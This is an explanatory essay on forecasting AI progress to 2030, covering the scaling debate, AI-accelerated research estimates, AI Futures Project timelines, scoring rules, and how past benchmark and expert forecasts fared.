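> On 31 December 2030, no AI model will be able to solve more than half of 100 unpublished puzzles that each take at least 1,000 moves. The model is given the rules and solved examples that take up to ten moves. It may write out its steps but not run programs.

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move and no way to correct mistakes would solve at most 37 of these puzzles on average, and the critic would probably win. At 99.99%, it could solve about 90.

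## Whether scaling will keep producing ability

The scaling hypothesis, which xuan found implausible, combines three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. The first is that a model's prediction error keeps falling as developers add compute and data. The second is that lower error keeps leading to useful ability, such as writing programs that work. The third and strongest is that broadly current methods are enough for some particular ability, such as running a research project for months.

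### What an error curve can predict

The falling error is the best-tested of these. The Chinchilla law reads in full

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model can predict. With GPT-3's compute, a compute-optimal model has an error of about 1.96. For GPT2030, with 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.75. The probability that the model gives to the correct next token (as a geometric mean) therefore rises from 14% to 17%, for 32,000 times the compute.

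Those three percentage points can't tell us whether GPT2030 will prove theorems, because most tokens are either easy to predict or a matter of chance, and skill matters only for the few that depend on following an argument. Applying the formula to GPT2030 is also a long extrapolation, since Chinchilla was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Steinhardt's forecasts depend on these claims to very different degrees.

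| Forecast for 2030 | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Speed and parallel copies | Developers keep buying chips and training on more data |
| Coding, hacking and theorem proving | More training keeps producing ability where a computer can check the work |
| Shared learning | Many short experiences add up to lasting skill |
| Several days of work without correction | Ability carries over to long tasks with little feedback |
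| A 40% chance of assembling a scale-replica Ferrari | Methods that work on text and code also work on physical tasks |

None of the rows strictly requires the error on ordinary text to keep falling, because other kinds of training can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of web pages. Even the first row depends indirectly on ability, because investors will stop paying for chips if models stop getting more useful.

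A forecast also has to specify whether it covers only larger versions of today's models or whatever the field invents. "A transformer trained with 10²⁸ FLOP will prove most theorems in this journal" is a claim about scaling. "An AI system will prove them by 2030" would also come true if a new architecture replaced the transformer in 2028 and proved them. The second claim deserves a higher probability, but its coming true would not show that scaling was enough. Steinhardt's method mixes the two, because he projected compute from scaling trends but also used the pace of improvement on benchmarks, which already includes the effect of past inventions. His projection therefore assumes that the field will keep inventing at roughly the same rate, without specifying what the inventions will be.

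### Doubts about human-level AI

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong evidence that few researchers at the time expected scaling to produce AGI, but it is weak evidence about GPT2030, because someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea can still expect superhuman programming without one.

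Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text carries too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The largest language models learn from roughly the same amount of data as text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He thinks human-level AI will need "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of actions, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build them. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use language models of the current type as the central part of an AI system.

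LeCun's argument bears most directly on the Ferrari, and there the evidence so far supports him. When a later reader checked the seven conditions in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, there was still no dishwashing robot. But progress in mathematics apparently didn't require the sensory experience that LeCun considers essential for general intelligence. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI thought it most likely that AI would have done the bulk of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, and one of them would not have been surprised if it were the Riemann hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof of that hypothesis followed in November 2026.

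The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes the link between prediction error and ability. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he wrote that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which may stop holding, and that predicting words well is different from understanding them. He expects neural networks to remain unreliable on problems unlike their training data unless developers combine them with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay. Marcus has since argued that models which write and run code are the kind of hybrid he recommended. He has a point, but whether tools count in his favor depends on the scope of the forecast. They do if it claims that bigger networks alone will suffice, but not if it claims that AI systems will do the task, because the tools are part of the system.

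### The wall of 2024

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and critics took it as evidence of the limit to scaling they had predicted. They were partly right about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that a year after GPT-4.5's release no leading company had done a substantially larger training run.

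They were wrong about progress as a whole. Developers moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to Sevilla and Edelman, xAI made Grok 4 by adding more reinforcement learning to Grok 3. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after reasoning models arrived as before. A forecast that gains would stop altogether failed within months, though one limited to gains from the 2023 recipe might have done fairly well.

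Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the most careful version of the argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, because they knew that more data and compute would bring some improvement. But the data is finite, and he did not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. Companies would have to go back to trying ideas, "just with big computers".

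Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning problems inspired by the benchmarks they want to score well on. This would explain how a model can pass hard tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and bring back the first.

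Sutskever later clarified his position. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but thought something important would still be missing. He thus expects scaling to produce more ability, but not the human kind of learning.

Nobody has tested his remark about 100 times the scale. Available estimates suggest that the largest training runs grew only 2.6-fold between Grok 4 and late 2026, and that a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, five times what Steinhardt assumed for GPT2030. His complaint about generalisation has held up better than the talk of scaling hitting a wall. Claude Opus 5 did well on ARC-AGI-3 but failed to repeat that success on similar puzzles, and the two highest-scoring models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard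 for its own employees.

He also found it confusing that AI's economic impact lagged so far behind its test scores. Measured by revenue, the gap has narrowed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's growth rate changed.

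### The price of reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works but doubts that companies can afford much more of it. His argument, made in two essays from autumn 2025, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* and *How Well Does RL Scale?*, starts from how little a model learns from each attempt at a task.

In pretraining, every token tells the model something, because it can compare its prediction with the token that came next. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes out a whole attempt and then learns only whether it succeeded. If p is the chance of success, that result carries at most

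−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This comes to one bit when p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. GPT-5 used at least 100,000 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a single bit can cost 100,000 tokens of writing. The cost per bit also rises as tasks get longer, and long tasks are what developers now want models to learn.

Ord then examined the charts that companies had published for their early reasoning models. Matching the gain from using 100 times as many tokens at answer time took roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold. This was feasible because it began as a tiny part of training, so the increase at most doubled total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total by a million, which would take ten years if training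 compute keeps growing 4-fold a year.

However, a bit about whether a program worked may improve a model's programming more than thousands of bits about which adjective a blogger chose. Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Sutskever told Patel that he expects them to use value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that abandons an approach after a thousand steps could learn from that decision immediately. Sutskever thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly.

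The slowdown that Ord's figures imply has not appeared. Sutskever cited reports that companies were already spending more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining by November 2025, which would mean that the cheap phase was over. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ord could still be right, because larger base models may have supplied much of the gain and hidden a decline in what reinforcement learning contributes. His argument implies that each further gain will cost more unless the methods improve, not that gains will suddenly stop.

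### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, has his own reason for doubt. In a June 2025 essay he argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from feedback, build up context and correct small mistakes over months. A model starts each session from the same weights. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, across white-collar work.

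The usual reply is that notes may be enough for a model that can read hundreds of pages in seconds. Developers also release new versions every few months, so some lessons are eventually trained into the weights. Results since then support both sides. Fable 5.2 can run engineering projects for days, but its predecessor made a cluttered chart for Epoch AI after seeing many examples of the house style, the kind of thing a new employee picks up in a few weeks.

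Patel's objection matters most for GPT2030's shared learning. Steinhardt assumed that a million copies could use a day's experience to improve the model's weights. If developers can't make that work outside subjects with checkable answers, the model could still be superhuman at mathematics and programming, but a company that used it would have to explain the same preferences repeatedly.

### The opposite objection

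Progress could be faster than a steady trend predicts, a possibility that the day-to-day argument about walls can hide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised it in a comment under Steinhardt's post. If GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, he wrote, then a model from 2027 should already speed it up substantially. The abilities Steinhardt projected for 2030 would then arrive earlier. The post predicted that GPT2030 would run machine-learning experiments and write up the results, but its projected dates did not account for that help.

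The best evidence on this question appeared in November 2026, after METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%.

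This number is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

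If the doubling is real, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and only the algorithms have sped up. Let c be the share of normal progress that comes from compute. For total progress to double, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

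(2 − c) / (1 − c)

which is 2.5 if c is a third and 3 if c is a half. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a gain in labor counts only as its square root, so a 2- to 3-fold speedup needs 4 to 9 times the labor. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner, which pushes Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12.

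It would be remarkable for AI to make a researcher ten times as fast, because the tasks it doesn't speed up can have taken at most a tenth of their time before. Thomas Kwa of METR, whose assumptions and conclusion others there dispute, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double useful output. One commenter in that discussion describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. Such self-reports are unreliable evidence, since programmers in an earlier METR trial took longer on their tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster.

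Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. Its safety policy defines a threshold of progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, the company stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a related early-warning threshold.

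### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses a model of this feedback to predict when AI will reach particular levels of ability. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with how efficiently software uses it. In the model, software improves faster as AI takes over coding and gets better at choosing experiments. That produces more capable AI, which takes over more of the research. Limited compute for experiments slows this loop.

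A simplified version uses three numbers. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. He guessed that AI could replace a company's software engineers once uplift reached 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, gives about September 2027. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range from a METR study, gives spring 2029. People who accept the method can therefore get dates a year and a half apart because they disagree about current uplift.

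The group's forecasts have moved a good deal. Its dates got later during 2025 and have come forward since.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | AI replaces a company's software engineers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (all forecasters) |

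*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons and to one new model's coding ability. The November change came mostly from METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

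METR's estimate was one that Lifland and colleagues' own model had considered unlikely. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 by November. They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which moved the median date for replacing researchers to February 2027. That date therefore comes from the rarest runs of a model that had just failed a test. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but they rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's low forecast is also some reason to doubt METR's estimate, which comes from a single, heavily redacted study. A probability well below Lifland and colleagues' seems right for the replacement of researchers in 2027, though a forecaster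 who gives it almost none is ignoring the best evidence available.

Google DeepMind's experience is a reason for caution, although its accounts differ. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that the company had found no significant speedup in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's above-trend result to more compute and organisational investment. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

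Both accounts could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, and AI would then be a major factor even though progress had not sped up. The October account is the better guide to the pace because it refers to a measured index, while the November one is a leader's judgement in an interview.

### Evidence to look for before 2030

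Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index should distinguish the broad views by the end of 2028. The record in November 2026 was 174. If it keeps rising at the steady pace of 14 points a year, it would reach about 204 by the end of 2028. It would reach about 234 at twice that pace, and about 189 at half that pace, which might happen if reinforcement learning became too expensive. At twice the steady pace, models would pass the steady trend's level for the end of 2030 about two years early.

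A high score on the index would not answer Sutskever's complaint, because the index consists of benchmarks. A better test is to compare progress on work that is easy to check with progress on work that isn't. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some easily checked software projects that take a person years or even decades. If horizons on research planning or design stay at hours while horizons on such projects grow, training is producing skill mainly where a computer can grade the work. If both grow together, models are generalising better than Sutskever thought.

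To test Patel's objection, an evaluator could give one AI system 200 similar jobs for the same client over eight weeks, with comments after each, and forbid the developer to retrain it. A good employee would repeat far fewer mistakes in the last week than in the first. LeCun's prediction that language models will be replaced will have failed if they are still the core of the leading systems in January 2030. However, a world model that reliably washes dishes before then would be strong evidence for his wider argument.

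The claim about research speed needs evidence from more than one company. METR could repeat its assessment in 2027 at Anthropic and at a laboratory that reports no acceleration, using the same index and fewer redactions. A company could also withhold its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a month and compare their progress with that of other teams. If Lifland and colleagues are right, teams without AI would hardly be able to compete by the end of 2027. If other work is the bottleneck, teams without AI would write much less code but make nearly as many discoveries.

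## Attaching probabilities, and how past forecasts scored

Until that evidence comes in, a forecaster has to put a probability on each claim about 2030. They can start from a fitted trend and use past forecasts to judge roughly how much to allow for what the trend leaves out.

### From a trend to a probability

A good first step in judging a forecast is to work out how much progress could slow before the forecast fails. One forecast is that AI will score at least 80% on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, by the end of 2027. Going from the November 2026 score of 41.3% to 80% requires the log-odds to rise by 1.74. At the past pace of 3.06 a year, they would rise by about 3.5 before the deadline, so the forecast would come true even if progress were half as fast.

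The next step is to list what could speed progress up or hold it back. Steinhardt did this in July 2022 when predicting what the record on MATH, the benchmark of competition mathematics, would be at the end of June 2023. The record was then 50.3%. He thought better ways of choosing among many attempted answers could easily add 8 points, training on more data about 5, and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5. He didn't expect all of these to happen, but he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points.

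The actual gain was 19 points, and Steinhardt later tried to work out where it came from. He attributed about 8 points to training GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to a larger model with a better balance of size and data. The most promising item on his list, better selection among answers, contributed nothing, because the result that used it came from a model trained on data the rules didn't allow. He had also forgotten that a new model would train on more general text, and that it might be worse than the old one in some respect. GPT-4 had less mathematical training than its predecessor, which he guessed had reduced the gain by a point.

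His total was roughly right although the list was not, which is a good reason to reserve some probability for "other". For the freelance claim, the possibilities might look like this:

| What happens | Probability | Chance of reaching 80% in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at more or less the past pace, or faster | 60% | 95% |
| Ambiguous briefs or strict judges keep scores near 80% or below | 15% | 10% |
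| Progress slows sharply, or official testing comes too late | 15% | 35% |
| Something not on the list | 10% | 50% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 69%, or about 70%. Allowing for a hidden ceiling lowers the probability from near-certainty to about 75%, and the other rows lower it a little more. All these numbers are judgements, but the table shows which ones matter. Moving another 15 percentage points from the first row to the second would lower the total to 56%. Finding out whether the benchmark has a ceiling would therefore help more than fitting the trend more carefully.

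A forecast of the score itself needs a range. If a forecaster is 90% sure that log-odds will rise at 0.25 to 1.25 times their past pace, the 90% range for the score at the end of 2027 is 63% to 98%. Continuing at the past pace would give 96%. The range is lopsided because the score can fall much further below the trend than it can rise above it.

Most people's ranges are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give a range they were 90% sure contained each answer. One question was how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but the ranges people gave were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell, two years before anyone knew the answer, that readers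 were overconfident. He found the same pattern on the other questions.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half the events on a list happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

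Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. For the freelance claim, the two rules give the following scores:

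| Forecast | Brier, if AI reaches 80% | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if AI reaches 80% | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they say 95% to sound decisive, their expected score worsens to 0.27. A rule that awarded points equal to the probability given to the correct answer would not be proper, because this forecaster would expect 0.58 points by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%.

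The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity. The log score suits forecasts used to prepare for disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. It can also grade a whole distribution, using the probability density the forecaster gave the actual value.

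A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If AI falls short of 80%, the 70% forecast will score worse than a 50% forecast would have, even though it may have been the best estimate available in 2026. Separating skill from luck takes dozens of forecasts on unrelated subjects.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and their forecasts for the first year were poor.

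| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results on two of the four questions, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the result and the questions were independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. But the same improvement in language models raised both scores, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence against the forecasts than two.

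The average prize was about $20 a question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may partly explain their errors. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast that had neither problem. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the top MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

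One reader of the results suggested that forecasters would have done better to start with how quickly scores rose on other new benchmarks, because researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021 and there was hardly a trend to extend. On a language test called LAMBADA, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would not have made 50% on MATH the most likely result, but it would have justified a much wider range.

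Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected MATH to pass 50% as early as 2025. After the 2022 results he registered his own predictions, which proved fairly accurate. The June 2023 record on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was similar and did slightly better.

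The Hypermind forecasters, who had an extra month of information, did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU. Their central MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that developers could reach 74.2% just by combining two published methods. Some relevant information was also secret. One participant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months.

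Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on general questions, mostly about politics and world events), and Hypermind. The AI experts and superforecasters had taken part in a separate 2022 tournament. That tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts against what Metaculus expected in August 2023, which made the ranking partly provisional. The ranking covers two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts along with the others.

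### Experts, superforecasters and crowds

The tournament's results for 2024 and 2025 have since come in. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who also tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

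| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

When these forecasts are scored as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' average log score is −1.6 and the superforecasters' is −2.6. Answering 50% each time would have scored −0.7.

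Across all the questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the climate results suggest why. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but the experts did so by more. For 2024, the experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' general doubt about rapid change made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI only because it moved fast in those years and they were more willing to believe it would.

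Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain for almost no work, but even the median showed no clear advantage over extending the trend. This supports extending the trend as a starting point and puts the burden of proof on anyone whose forecast departs far from it.

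An older contest suggests that underestimation is specific to certain kinds of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The Metaculus crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, so the forecasts overall had no detectable bias. About 70% of them scored better than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range, which is a low bar. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so they are weak evidence about AI.

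The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called LEAP. Benchmark forecasts have still been too low. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the record on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. Luck can hardly explain a result that came five years early, though one reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and a couple of lucky ones would have mattered.

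In spring 2026 the panel predicted what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Superforecasters may once have been more sceptical about AI than experts, but they no longer are on this question.

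Mathematics produced the largest error. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, and AI solved one in September 2026. LEAP's experts were much closer, but still late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that they gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

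### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts in AI Digest's survey about 2025 were more accurate. Most of the 421 participants had some experience in AI, though few had more than five years. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Value when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
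|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
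| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressively close, partly because some people answered the survey after OpenAI announced the scores of its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* found that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement, so the progress they had predicted for a whole year happened within weeks.

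Epoch AI looked at the reasons participants gave. On Cybench, some had not extended the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. A few predicted average RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which the limits of the individual tasks make impossible. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

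The participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks, giving 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Almost two-thirds of the total error came from the 30% forecast. According to Epoch AI, participants had doubted that models could help people with little training to make such weapons.

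Scenarios are harder to score because they rarely include a probability for each event. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story, and estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had been much slower, with a record of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

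The group got 65% by averaging within each category first, because nearly half of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%, and in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Todd also notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

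Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions in it about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo had expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. The grading took about an hour and relied largely on intuition, so the exact count deserves little weight.

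Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey, attached probabilities to ten concrete tasks for 2026. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. She checked these forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
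| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent story or text game: not done |
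| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

If Cotra was calibrated, about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks should be done by the end of December. The August count was already close to that with four and a half months left, which fits her conclusion that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but ten tasks are too few to establish much more. Her numerical forecasts were also too low. She predicted that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

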